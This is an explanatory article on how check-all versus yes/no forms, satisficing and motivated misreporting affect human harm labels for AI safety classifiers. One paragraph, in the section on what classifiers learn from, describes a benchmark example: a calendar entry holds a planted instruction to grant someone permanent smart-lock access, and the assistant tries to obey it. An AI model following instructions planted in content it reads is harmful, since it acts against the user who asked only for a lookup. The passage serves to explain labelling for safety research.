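# Satisficing and question format effects in multi-label harm annotation

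## How harm labels are collected

Multi-label harm annotation means giving a text, image or conversation a label for every category of harm that applies to it. Safety classifiers are models trained on these labels to decide whether a prompt or response is harmful, and often in which ways. Annotators are usually people and sometimes language models. Human annotators mostly work through on-screen forms that resemble web surveys, and survey researchers have known for decades that a form's design affects the answers. Many people also satisfice, which means they give an answer that seems good enough instead of thinking as carefully as the question requires. An annotator who satisficed would leave some harms unmarked, and the classifier would learn to treat those harms as absent from the example.

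### What a safety classifier learns from

Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, describe an NVIDIA classifier that rates a user's message, and the chatbot's answer if there is one, as safe or unsafe. The input can also include an image, and on request the classifier lists the harm categories involved. Its developers trained it on inputs paired with correct outputs, so every training example needed a verdict, and unsafe examples also needed a list of categories. The categories are useful because a service that blocks a request usually has to give the user a reason, as Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) point out in *AEGIS2.0*.

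A project's harm taxonomy is its list of harm categories and their definitions, and there is no standard one. *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) sorts YouTube videos into six kinds of harm, including clickbait. NVIDIA's classifier uses 24 categories by default, including violence, profanity, malware and economic harm. Taxonomies also divide harms differently. Ghosh and colleagues separate harassment from hate, while *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines both with discrimination in one category. The same insult could therefore get two labels in the first dataset and one in the second.

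One example can carry several harms because the categories describe different aspects of it, such as the subject, the method and the victim. In an example from Mo and colleagues, a user asks an AI assistant to look up a calendar entry. The entry contains a planted instruction to grant someone permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the assistant tries to obey. They label this as agent safety (the assistant followed instructions from untrusted text), cyberattack (the instruction opens a lock to another person) and non-violent unethical behaviour (the user never consented). Of the 16,423 unsafe examples in their benchmark, 5,776 (35.17%) have two or more labels. If annotators overlook second and third harms, the true share is higher.

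Some projects avoid the problem by allowing only one label. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of test prompts in Kazakh, assigns each prompt to the category of its main harmful intent and uses precedence rules for borderline cases. For example, exploitation of a minor outranks everything else. It acknowledges that some prompts span several harms but uses a single label for clarity.

### Two ways to ask

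Suppose a user sends a chatbot this request: "Write a text that looks as if it came from our landlord. Tell my flatmate he'll lose his parking space unless he sends me the passcode to his phone." The request involves deception, a threat and an attempt to invade the flatmate's privacy. An annotator might see it on either of these forms.

| Check-all format | Yes/no format |
|---|---|
| *Tick every category that applies.* | *Answer yes or no for each category.* |
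| ☐ Violence | Violence: ○ yes ○ no |
| ☐ Deception | Deception: ○ yes ○ no |
| ☐ Profanity | Profanity: ○ yes ○ no |
| ☐ Threat | Threat: ○ yes ○ no |
| ☐ Self-harm | Self-harm: ○ yes ○ no |
| ☐ Privacy violation | Privacy violation: ○ yes ○ no |

Survey researchers also call the yes/no format forced choice, because respondents must answer every item before moving on. Both forms record each example as a row of K numbers, one per category, with 1 if the category applies and 0 if it does not. A careful annotator would produce 0 1 0 1 0 1 for the landlord message on either form.

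On a check-all form, every category starts at zero. If an annotator ticks only "Deception" and submits the form, the zero for privacy looks the same as if the annotator had considered privacy and rejected it. On a yes/no form, the annotator has to click "no" for privacy, so the zero records an answer, though it may be a thoughtless one. An omission is a category that applies to an example but that the annotator did not tick. Omissions lower a category's label rate, the share of examples that receive the label, and they can't be identified in the finished data without going back to the examples.

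The annotation instrument is everything the annotator sees and answers. It includes the question format, the instructions, the order of the options and the way the questions are divided across screens. A project can show the options in one fixed order or shuffle them for each annotator. Randomising the examples is a separate decision. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, randomised which images went to which people, which does not change the order of the options.

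### How two projects did it

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is an old dataset for this field, but Mo and colleagues took 4,425 examples from it for their 2026 benchmark. Ji, Liu and colleagues started with questions written to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers and generated the answers with a small language model. Over 70 crowdworkers then judged the question-answer pairs against 14 harm categories, and a pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. In the first release, of about 30,000 pairs, one person judged each pair. In the larger release, each pair received 3.34 annotations on average, and the crowdworkers agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.68% of the time. About 55% of the labels in that release were "unsafe", so people labelling at random at the same rate would agree about 51% of the time.

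That 81.68% agreement covers only the overall verdict. If one annotator marks the landlord message as a threat and another marks it as a privacy violation, they count as agreeing because both marked it unsafe. Agreement on categories can be much lower. Jo and Wojcieszak had more than one trained student label some of their videos, and the students agreed on whether a video was harmful 88% of the time. For single categories, agreement ranged from 87.36% for addictive content to 58.84% for hate and harassment.

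For the first two weeks, Ji and colleagues had crowdworkers judge safety and rank rival answers in a single step, and the research team rejected every batch. The team then split the work into two stages, so that annotators went through the 14 categories before ranking the answers. Over two months, the crowdworkers' agreement with the research team rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues attribute much of the increase to the new procedure, which they describe as breaking their standards down into "a series of binary choice questions".

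This is weak evidence for the yes/no format. The crowdworkers had two months of practice in the meantime, and the research team received their questions almost daily. The comparison is also between 14 specific questions and one vague one, so it does not show whether 14 yes/no questions work better than a list of 14 boxes. It is unclear which of these last two formats the crowdworkers saw. Ji and colleagues' phrase "binary choice questions" suggests a yes or no for each category, but elsewhere they speak only of a "multi-classification process". They do not describe the labelling screen, the order of its options, or whether that order ever changed. Their written guidelines begin with hate speech and end with child abuse, and the screen may or may not have used that order.

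Aegis 2.0, an NVIDIA dataset built by Ghosh and colleagues, used a smaller team of twelve annotators. They labelled prompts and conversations, with at least three annotations for each. They chose among 12 core categories plus "Safe", "Needs Caution" for ambiguous cases, and "Other", where they could write in a harm that wasn't listed. Ghosh and colleagues later sorted the write-ins into nine finer categories. They report about 74% agreement between annotators but do not specify whether this refers to the safe/unsafe verdict or to the categories.

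The Aegis 2.0 instructions tell annotators to "select the minimum set of category(s) the text belongs to" and to keep overlap between categories as low as possible. Annotators may apply three or four labels where the context calls for them, but they should not tag a text with everything. The minimum-set rule makes omissions hard to count, because a blank can mean that the annotator rejected the category, overlooked it, or saw that it applied and dropped it as redundant. One published example, a request for help with posting a bomb undetected, is labeled for illegal weapons and criminal planning but not for violence. The annotator may have been following the rule or may have overlooked the category, and the data don't show which.

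The instructions also let each annotator decide whether to settle on "Safe" first or to reach it by eliminating the harms one at a time, which take quite different amounts of work. Ghosh and colleagues print a picture of their interface, but their text does not specify the question format, the order of the categories or whether the interface shuffled them. An instruction to "select" a "set" fits a check-all list better than a series of yes/no questions, though that is an inference from the wording.

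Papers on newer projects give little more detail about question format. Singh and colleagues, who adapted the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy for NVIDIA's 2026 classifier, report that a single annotator labelled each prompt, image and response, that a quality check sent flagged items back to the same person, and that an audit sampled 10% of the results. They report that one way of gathering prompts and images was 25–30% slower than another, but not how the form asked about harm categories. With one annotator per item, a label the annotator omits stays missing unless a checker notices.

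*Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users who are deluded or in distress, documents its instrument more fully. Five annotators scored conversation turns in a browser tool that showed the conversation on the left and the questions on the right, one at a time. They could not start the task until they had opened the definitions of all seven qualities to be scored. The study shows that annotators can answer a separate question for each category, with the definitions read in advance, at least when each person scores 23 to 100 turns. However, they were rating safety and empathy on a scale, not doing multi-label harm annotation.

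### What an annotator does to produce a label

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps: comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) describe these steps for AI researchers in *Position*.

In comprehension, the annotator works out what the question and the options mean. Harm taxonomies make this difficult. The violence category in BeaverTails includes incitement and aiding and abetting crimes, so an annotator who goes by the everyday meaning of "violence" will leave it unticked in some cases where the guidelines require it. In retrieval, a survey respondent searches memory, for example for the date of their last visit to a doctor. An annotator has the text on the screen and retrieves the relevant detail in it, the rule in the guidelines that covers it, and perhaps the decision on a similar case last week. In integration, the annotator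 combines these into a judgment, for example that the flatmate's privacy is at stake because he would be giving up his passcode under pressure to someone he has not identified. In mapping, the annotator fits the judgment to the available options. An annotator who thinks of the landlord message as bullying will find no such option on the form above and has to decide whether "Threat" is close enough.

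People do not always take the steps in order. Eckman and colleagues note that reading the options can lead a respondent to reinterpret the question or bring new information to mind. This may be the most important part of the model for harm labels, because an annotator may notice the passcode only on reading "Privacy violation" and would miss that reminder if they stopped at "Deception". In the yes/no format, annotators are asked to go through the four steps again for every category, while in the check-all format they decide how many times to do so.

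### How far labelling resembles a survey

Eckman and colleagues argue that findings about survey respondents should help predict how annotators behave. In both tasks, a person reads a question on a screen and picks from a closed set of answers. Both also require answers that reflect people's real judgments, and a group of people who represent the right population. From these similarities, they derive hypotheses about wording, order and format. On format, they report that survey research favours the yes/no version. They present most of these hypotheses as still to be tested on annotators, and they acknowledge where the two tasks differ.

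Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while annotators judge something outside themselves. An annotator can reread the text, but a respondent who forgets a doctor's visit has lost the information, so some errors ought to be rarer in labelling. However, annotators have to learn and apply definitions that other people wrote, which respondents rarely have to do for something like a doctor's visit. Some annotation is closer to a survey because it asks for personal opinion, such as which of two chatbot answers is more helpful.

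Repetition is probably the larger difference between surveys and annotation. Survey respondents answer many different questions, while annotators answer the same question about thousands of examples. If the work was divided evenly, each BeaverTails crowdworker made up to about 4,800 judgments and each Aegis 2.0 annotator about 7,200. Eckman and colleagues suggest that annotators may become more accurate with experience, or may get bored and start taking shortcuts. It is also unclear how repetition changes the effect of the form's layout. Someone who has seen a list of 14 categories several thousand times knows what is at the bottom without reading that far, so the order of the list could matter less than it does in a survey. But that person may equally have fallen into the habit of using the same four or five boxes.

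Annotators are also supervised more closely than most survey respondents. AIJet, the firm that supplied the BeaverTails crowdworkers, selected them from a pool of roughly 200 using a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. The researchers could also send back whole batches of work. This supervision should discourage careless work in general, but it will prevent fewer omissions if the checkers look mainly at the safe/unsafe verdict, since a missing second label doesn't change that verdict.

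Surveys and harm annotation also differ in purpose. A survey on health insurance aims to estimate what share of the population has none, and individual mistakes do little damage as long as they cancel out in the total. Developers collect harm labels to train a model to label new texts, so it matters which examples the mistakes fall on. If annotators missed privacy violations mainly where they had already ticked "Deception", the overall label rate for privacy might fall only slightly, but the classifier would be trained on many deceptive requests for passcodes that were wrongly labeled as no threat to privacy.

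## How people save effort when answering

Which harm labels annotators miss depends partly on why they miss them. Survey researchers often explain careless answers as satisficing, which means settling for a good enough outcome. The social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1956 to describe how people and organisations make decisions. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin applied it to questionnaires in 1987, and Krosnick developed it into a fuller theory in 1991.

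### Krosnick's theory

Krosnick assumed that thinking carefully about question after question is tiring, so many respondents lower their standards at some point. He distinguished two degrees of this. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps of answering, but less thoroughly. They pick the first acceptable option instead of comparing all of them, or they agree with whatever the question asserts. In strong satisficing, they skip at least one step. They say "don't know" instead of forming an opinion, give every item in a list the same rating, endorse keeping things as they are, or choose at random, which Krosnick called "mental coin-flipping".

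Non-differentiation is survey researchers' term for giving every item the same rating. Its most visible form is straightlining, or clicking the same position all the way down a grid. An annotator who marked twenty messages in a row as safe after glancing at each would be doing much the same. An annotator who ticked "Deception" for the landlord message and moved on without really considering the other categories would be satisficing weakly.

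"Don't know" answers may be less of a problem in labelling than in surveys. Eckman and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which half the annotators had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same.

According to Krosnick, people satisfice more when the task is difficult, when they are less able to do it and when they are less motivated. Ability includes general thinking skills and knowledge of the subject. Motivation depends on things like whether the topic matters to the respondent and whether anyone will hold them accountable for their answers. Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, give his formula:

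p(satisficing) = (a₁ × task difficulty) / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are the weights of the conditions. Because the conditions multiply, low motivation should increase satisficing more on a hard task than on an easy one. Suppose all the weights are 1, ability is 1, and motivation falls from 1 to 0.5. On an easy task with a difficulty of 0.2, the result rises from 0.2 to 0.4. On a task twice as hard, it rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The formula is only approximate, since the result can exceed 1, but researchers can test whether the conditions interact this way.

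Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 articles, published between 1987 and 2015, that compared groups of respondents who should satisfice to different degrees. Difficulty made a statistically significant difference in 58 of the 78 articles that looked at it, motivation in 39 of 57, and ability in 39 of 64. The multiplication has less support. Of the 64 articles that covered more than one condition, only half reported a significant interaction. The results also varied by behaviour:

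| Behaviour | Degree of satisficing | Articles that examined it | Effect in the predicted direction | Effect in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring options because of their place in the list | Weak | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Acquiescence (saying yes whatever the question) | Weak | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| "Don't know" answers | Strong | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Non-differentiation | Strong | 37 | 15 | 12 |

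These counts probably overstate support for the theory, because journals are more likely to publish significant results. Even so, they support it much more strongly for list order than for acquiescence. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people and cultures differ in how readily they say yes, for reasons unrelated to effort. For harm labels, satisficing is therefore a better-supported explanation for errors on a check-all form than for false yeses on a yes/no form.

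The evidence on motivation is also more mixed than the totals suggest. *Satisficing* is an early report on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. It found more satisficing among people with less cognitive sophistication, as Krosnick's theory predicts, but not among people who cared little about the topic.

### Long questionnaires and unread instructions

Respondents take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer, according to the survey research that Eckman and colleagues summarise. Respondents also tend not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they believe they already understand a term. Eckman and colleagues do not report the size of these effects.

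The last finding is a problem for harm taxonomies, which give familiar words unusual meanings. Few annotators will think they need to look up "violence", even where a taxonomy defines it as broadly as BeaverTails does. *Lost in Delusion* made annotators open every definition first, but this solves only part of the problem, because they can open a definition without reading it.

Annotators can speed up within a very short task. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each person checked ten tables, spending an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three and 48 seconds on each of the other seven. The drop may simply reflect practice, since people had learned the rules and layout by the fourth table.

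### Saying "no" to avoid more questions

Some people save effort by giving answers they know are false. Surveys often contain filter questions, such as "Did you buy any furniture last month?", where a "yes" leads to questions about what the person bought and how much it cost. After a few of these, respondents may realise that "no" is quicker. Bach and colleagues (2020), in *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*, call this motivated misreporting and define it as deliberately giving inaccurate answers to make the survey less of a burden. It goes further than satisficing because the person may have worked out the right answer before giving the wrong one.

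To test whether people answer "no" to avoid follow-up questions, researchers vary when the follow-ups appear. In the interleaved format, the follow-ups come right after each "yes", so respondents can learn that a "yes" leads to more questions. In the grouped format, respondents answer a whole set of filter questions before they see any follow-ups.

Early experiments found fewer yes answers to later filter questions in the interleaved format, but they asked about mental health, and respondents may have wanted to avoid the subject rather than the extra work. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, therefore used mainly non-sensitive topics. The format still had an effect, which grew as respondents went through more filter questions and was larger when the follow-ups were harder. We would expect both results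 if respondents were learning to avoid work.

Tourangeau, Kreuter and Eckman (2012) studied the questions that decide whether a household takes part in a survey. In a telephone survey of people aged 35 to 55, they asked some households directly whether anyone in that age range lived there, and asked others to list everyone in the household. Wagner (2013), in *undercoverage issues*, reports that the direct question identified fewer eligible households. That question also makes it obvious which answer will end the call. However, Wagner points out that surveys using full household lists can miss eligible people too, so hiding the criterion does not solve the whole problem.

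Respondents may say yes more often in the grouped format because they give false noes in the interleaved format, or because they give false yeses in the grouped format out of acquiescence. A higher number of yeses therefore does not prove that the grouped answers are more accurate. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, compared telephone answers with administrative records to test both explanations. They found strong support for false noes and less for acquiescence, and concluded that the grouped answers were more accurate, though they also found that the underreporting does not always occur.

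Kreuter and colleagues could also check some of the respondents' answers, and they found no evidence that grouping reduced errors in the filter questions. Grouping also left more of the follow-up questions unanswered. Some respondents may have said "yes" before they knew it would lead to more questions, and then declined to answer them. The evidence that people say "no" more often when "yes" brings extra work is therefore stronger than the evidence that grouping improves the data overall.

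A more recent experiment shows how quickly the habit can form. *Asking follow-up probes for selected responses in survey scales can affect responses* (2026) used a 12-item health questionnaire with two possible answers to each item. A random half of an online sample got a follow-up question every time they gave an answer that suggested psychological distress. This half gave fewer such answers than the control group, and the gap widened as they went on. By the last few items, the control group was about twice as likely to report a problem. Both groups received the same kind of fixed payment, but the follow-ups took time, so the control group earned about twice as much per hour.

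Answering "yes" can lead to many extra questions. *Using Digital Technologies in Clinical HIV Research* describes a phone diary in which young men reported their sexual behaviour each day. Those who reported no partners answered 38 questions, while those who reported five could get up to 748. Participants tended to report fewer partners than they had.

### What happens when "safe" ends the task

A harm annotation form can create the same incentive. Suppose the form first asks whether a message is safe. Answering "safe" brings up the next message, while answering "unsafe" opens a yes/no question for each of 24 categories. Marking the landlord message as safe then takes one click, and marking it as unsafe takes 25. An annotator would learn this the first time they marked a message unsafe, and could then save clicks on thousands of others by answering "safe". The temptation would probably be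 strongest for borderline messages, where "safe" is easy to defend.

The closest test with annotators is the emissions study by Beck and colleagues. For each table, the researchers wrote a figure, sometimes with a deliberate error, and presented it as an AI's answer. Annotators marked each figure as correct or incorrect. To reject a figure, half of them only had to click "incorrect", while the other half also had to type in the right one.

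Annotators who had to type rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong ones but mistakenly rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but this difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for factors such as age and time spent. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to report a problem, whether or not there was one.

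If the same thing happened in harm annotation, the dataset would contain fewer harmless messages marked as unsafe and more harmful messages marked as safe. Accuracy on the safe/unsafe verdict could stay flat, so a project that tracked only accuracy could miss the change. However, Beck and colleagues describe the tendency they found as weak, and checking numbers in a table is quite different from judging a threat.

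Quality checks might also change which shortcut annotators take. A checker who compares safe/unsafe verdicts will catch a false "safe", so an annotator who wants to save time without being caught can instead mark the message as unsafe and tick only one obvious category on a check-all form. This would be more attractive if the form required details about every ticked category, such as its severity or the words that show it, because each extra tick would add work. No experiment described here has tested either prediction on harm labels.

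### Why harm annotation invites shortcuts

Harm annotation can meet all three of Krosnick's conditions. The task is difficult when the taxonomy is long. With the 24 default categories of NVIDIA's classifier, a careful annotator makes 24 judgments about each message, several of them between neighbouring categories. Annotators also vary in ability. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes a study of US residents in which people whose first language was not English labelled significantly fewer tweets as hateful. Some may have found the tweets hard to read and given up early, but others may have missed slang or sarcasm.

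Repetition is likely to wear down annotators' motivation. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) argue in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* that it could make annotation even more vulnerable to fatigue and boredom than surveys are. Their claim is a judgment from course slides, not an experimental result, but Beck reports that annotators became slightly less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as a task went on. Close supervision may offset some of the effect of repetition.

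Paying annotators per item rewards speed. At a hypothetical 10 cents per message, an annotator who takes 40 seconds per message earns $9 an hour, and one who takes 20 seconds earns $18. According to Beck, money was by far the most important motive in an analysis of a large forum for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small online tasks for pay.

Higher pay may not fix the problem. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed MTurk workers about how they do their jobs. One said that very high pay makes people rush, because everyone wants to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. Of those surveyed, 73.0% said that bonuses make them put in more effort. But when Beck and colleagues offered half of their annotators a chance at a bonus, accuracy did not improve. The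 bonus was £0.75 on top of a £1.95 payment, and only the most accurate 10% would get it, so many annotators may have thought it wasn't worth the extra effort.

Distressing material gives annotators another reason to cut corners, one that people answering a survey about health insurance don't really have. Someone reading their fortieth description of child abuse that day may want to finish with it as fast as possible. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 23.7% of workers said offensive content would make them choose not to complete a task, and 20.4% said it would make them answer untruthfully. The answer option gave identifying harmful language as an example, so it covers harm annotation.

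Huang and colleagues collected 207 responses and dropped 59 as spam or incomplete, so the 20.4% figure represents about 30 people. They asked workers which types of question "will cause you to answer untruthfully", so the figure is the share of workers who admitted to a tendency, not the share of harm labels that are false. Someone who gave one false answer years ago could tick the same box as someone who gives them every day.

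The workers may also have had motives other than saving effort. Huang and colleagues quote a worker who answers honestly 99% of the time but hides mental health problems, because researchers have been known to call the police to check on people. But the survey could have underestimated the problem, because people don't always admit to lying and offensive content was ninth of eleven options in a select-all list, a format that tends to undercount. The survey is good evidence that some annotators knowingly give false answers about offensive material, but it isn't a reliable measure of how often they do it.

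### Telling low effort from confusion and disagreement

Annotators might leave "Threat" unticked for the landlord message for different reasons. One may have satisficed by not reading the list past "Deception". Another may have read the whole list but misunderstood the category, assuming that "Threat" meant physical violence. A third may have understood the definition and decided that losing a parking space is too minor to count. All three leave the same blank in the data. A less tiring form might help the first annotator, and a clearer definition might help the second. The third disagrees with whoever would have ticked the box and would give the same answer however hard they tried, and a project has to decide whether that answer is an error at all.

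Roberts and colleagues found that very few survey studies measured satisficing directly. Most looked for the answers that satisficing should produce and assumed that it had caused them. When the expected pattern did not appear, researchers usually concluded that respondents had not satisficed in that survey, rather than that the theory was wrong. Deciding what counted as evidence was also hard. When two members of the review team read the same article, they agreed only 66.7% of the time on whether it had measured motivation.

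Roberts and colleagues also point out that few articles examine whether satisficing is deliberate. Krosnick's account suggests that people choose to spend less energy, but people also take mental shortcuts without noticing. An annotator who takes such a shortcut unknowingly could sincerely report having considered every category.

Time on screen is not a very good measure of effort. In the emissions study, Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between total time and accuracy. A more detailed analysis linked more time to higher accuracy and fewer missed errors, but also to more false alarms. Minimum times don't help much either. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 41.5% of workers said that when a task has a minimum time, they fill the extra minutes by doing other things.

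Beck and colleagues' results also show how much confusion can contribute to mistakes. Their annotators caught 82% of the errors that involved a misspelt number and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Some may have skipped the rules to save effort, even though these were printed at the bottom of every screen. But the bonus did not improve accuracy, and Beck and colleagues suggest that many annotators were already doing their best on a hard task. The same could be true of annotators deciding whether a message counts as harassment, hate or both.

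Researchers can separate effort from the other explanations without measuring it, by randomly assigning people forms that take different amounts of work. In the 2026 health questionnaire, a random subset of respondents got the follow-up questions, so the two groups should have been equally distressed, confused and likely to interpret an item in an unusual way. The follow-ups are therefore the best explanation for the gap in their answers. An annotation project could randomly assign annotators one of two versions of its form and estimate how many labels it loses by using the more laborious one.

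## Why tick-all lists undercount

Survey researchers have run many experiments that give some respondents a check-all list and ask others yes or no about each option. The people with the list nearly always select fewer options. Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues reviewed this research in *Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes* (2015) and found that people chose 1.42 times as many options in the yes/no format. If all the yes/no answers were correct, a check-all list would miss about 30% of the options that apply. But some of the extra yeses may be false, and researchers have not settled how many.

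### What a blank box can mean

Seymour Sudman and Norman Bradburn advised against check-all lists in their 1982 handbook *Asking Questions* because nobody can tell what a blank box means. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) summarise their reasons in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*. A respondent may leave a box blank because the option doesn't apply, they are undecided about it, or they overlooked it. A respondent who satisfices may also tick one or two options, decide that is enough, and move on.

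An annotator may leave "Privacy violation" blank for the landlord message for any of these reasons. A yes/no form makes them answer for that category, even if they would otherwise have stopped at "Deception". If the form lets people skip questions, a skipped question is recorded as missing, not as a "no". Annotators may still answer "no" carelessly, but doing so saves them less work. Thomas and Klein (2006) point out in *Merely Incidental?* that leaving a box blank on a list takes no effort, whereas "yes" and "no" take equal effort in a grid. With 24 harm categories, an annotator doing the least possible work can finish a check-all list with one click but needs 24 clicks on a yes/no form.

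### How large the gap is

Rasinski, Mingay and Bradburn (1994) ran the earliest published experiment that Smyth and colleagues knew of, using a mail survey from a national study of American students. Half the respondents got three questions as check-all lists, and the other half got the same questions in yes/no form. On one question, the yes/no group chose 2.47 options on average and the check-all group chose 1.53. The gaps on the other two were smaller (3.03 against 2.86, and 1.18 against 0.96), but all three were statistically significant.

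Smyth and colleagues made 16 comparisons between yes/no and check-all formats among students at Washington State University, in two web surveys and one paper survey. The questions covered topics such as the sports teams students followed, where they ate on campus and how the university should adjust its budget. Each question had between 9 and 15 options. The yes/no groups chose 5.0 options per question on average, and the check-all groups chose 4.1. The yes/no average was higher in all 16 comparisons, and 15 of the differences were statistically significant. Dividing each difference by the number of options in the question gives an average gap of about 7 percentage points per option.

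Thomas and Klein found almost the same gap in five web experiments. On average, 51.7% of people said "yes" to an option in a yes/no grid, and 44.5% ticked it on a tick-all list. In their largest experiment, with 25,800 respondents across eight countries and five languages, the yes/no format produced higher totals in every country.

Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, report a 2018 Pew Research Center experiment that asked 4,581 US adults about 12 unpleasant events. Six items covered only the respondent, and six also covered their family. A random half saw check-all lists and the other half answered yes/no questions. Respondents reported all 12 events more often in the yes/no format, by 8 percentage points on average. The largest gap was 16 points, for being overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman (52% against 36%). Pew now uses yes/no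 questions in its online surveys whenever it can.

Not every experiment finds a gap. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* describes two small experiments in which American adults marked which shopping websites they had used. With 201 people, a yes/no grid and a check-all list both produced 54.1%. With 260 people, separate yes/no questions produced 58.5% and the list produced 55.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Respondents strongly preferred lists. However, the lists had only four or six options, all well-known websites, so there was little to overlook. The first experiment was also too small to rule out a gap of about 4 points.

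The same article argues that the gaps in most earlier research were too small to matter, at 2 points or less. This is partly an arithmetic error. For example, it puts the gap at 0.9 points for a web survey in *Does “Yes or No” on the Telephone Mean the Same...* (Smyth, Christian and Dillman, 2008), because it divides the average number of ticks per question by the total number of options across all questions. The paper's own figures are 42.3% for yes/no and 38.3% for check-all, a gap of 4 points.

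The ranking of the options hardly changes between formats. Callegaro and colleagues found this across the experiments they reviewed, and Thomas and Klein found a correlation of 0.981 between the percentages from the two formats. In Pew's 2018 experiment, the order of the six personal events was identical, and in the family set only bankruptcy and addiction treatment swapped places. A pollster who wants to know which problem is most common can therefore use either format, but in a harm dataset each message needs the right labels. If a list lost 30% of the ticks in every category, the ranking would stay the same but thousands of messages would be mislabelled.

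Comparing figures collected in different formats can also mislead researchers. A writer for the political science site Good Authority noticed that a large American election survey asked people in 2016 to select the immigration policies they supported from a list, but in 2020 asked them to support or oppose each one. Support jumped when the format changed, and researchers could easily have mistaken the jump for a change in public opinion. Someone comparing how often threats appear in two harm datasets could make the same mistake if the datasets were labeled in different formats.

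### Do people think harder about yes/no questions?

Yes/no questions take longer to answer than check-all questions. In the two web surveys that Smyth and colleagues published in 2006, the yes/no groups took at least 45% longer on every question and about two and a half times as long on average. One question listed 14 criteria for admitting students to the university. The yes/no group spent 42 seconds on it, while the check-all group spent 13 seconds, which is less than a second per criterion, including the time needed to read the question.

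Clicking "no" took some of the extra time, but Smyth and colleagues argue that it can't account for all of it. They compared fast and slow respondents to look for signs of extra thought. On check-all lists, people who took longer than average ticked 5.6 options, while everyone else ticked 3.7. Speed made little difference in the yes/no format, where slower people said "yes" to 5.2 options and faster people to 5.0. They conclude that most people consider every option when asked yes/no questions, but that about two-thirds of those given a list answer too quickly to do so. The fast list respondents also tended to favour options near the top, as expected if they were satisficing.

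But the comparison of fast and slow respondents is weaker evidence than it first appears, because ticking more boxes takes more time. A student who uses nine campus services will take longer over a list than one who uses two, even if both read it equally carefully. On a yes/no form, both click the same number of times, so the link between speed and number of yeses could disappear without anyone thinking harder.

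*Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"* (Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, 2015) repeated an earlier test with a sample of British adults, and also found that taking more time over a list did not make people answer as they would have answered yes/no questions. The survey asked people, either face to face or on the web, which of eight measures would reduce poverty and which of eight things they liked about their neighbourhood. All 16 items were chosen more often in the yes/no format, by an average of about 25 percentage points for poverty and 23 for neighbourhoods. People who spent longer than average on the poverty list still ticked only 3.70 measures on average, compared with 5.34 in the yes/no group as a whole. The neighbourhood question showed a similar difference, and the faster respondents did not favour the top half of either list.

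Thomas and Klein's timings are also inconclusive. Their yes/no grids took 4 seconds longer than lists for five items and 11.6 seconds longer for 14 items. That is about 0.8 seconds per item, and much of it could be time spent clicking. Their experiment on list length gives better evidence of satisficing. They asked people which products they had bought at a convenience store, and showed everyone the same five products, either alone or mixed with 5, 10 or 15 others. On the check-all form, people ticked an average of 2.28 of the five when these stood alone and 2.04 when the list was longer. In the yes/no format, the drop from 2.55 to 2.46 was not statistically significant. The extra products could not have changed what people had bought, so the longer lists seem to have made them miss some purchases. The effect is modest, and Thomas and Klein tested for it only after seeing the data, but it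 suggests that annotators may also miss labels when they tick from a list of 14 or 24 categories.

Eye-tracking evidence is mixed on whether extra attention explains why forced-choice questions get more yeses than tick-all lists. Nichols, Feuer and Kephart (2019), in *Using Eye Tracking to Confirm Usability Issues with Forced-Choice Response Options*, summarise a study by the survey researcher Cornelia Neuert, who found different results for opinion and factual questions. Extra attention could not explain the additional yeses on factual questions.

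### Do yes/no questions produce false yeses?

One possible explanation is acquiescence, or automatic yes-saying. Callegaro and colleagues propose it as an alternative to deeper thought, though they say both could contribute. A decade later, Kaplan, Yu and Williams (2025), of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, still listed the choice between the two explanations as an open question.

Smyth and colleagues tested for acquiescence in their 2006 study by adding a third answer, "neutral" or "don't know", to two of their yes/no questions. If undecided people had been saying "yes" to avoid being disagreeable, some of them should have switched to the new answer, reducing the number of yeses. That number didn't fall on either question. On the question about sports teams, most of the people who chose "neutral" seem to have been people who would otherwise have said "no". This is good evidence that undecided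 people weren't inflating the count. It is weaker evidence about people who click "yes" without thinking, since they have no particular reason to switch to "neutral".

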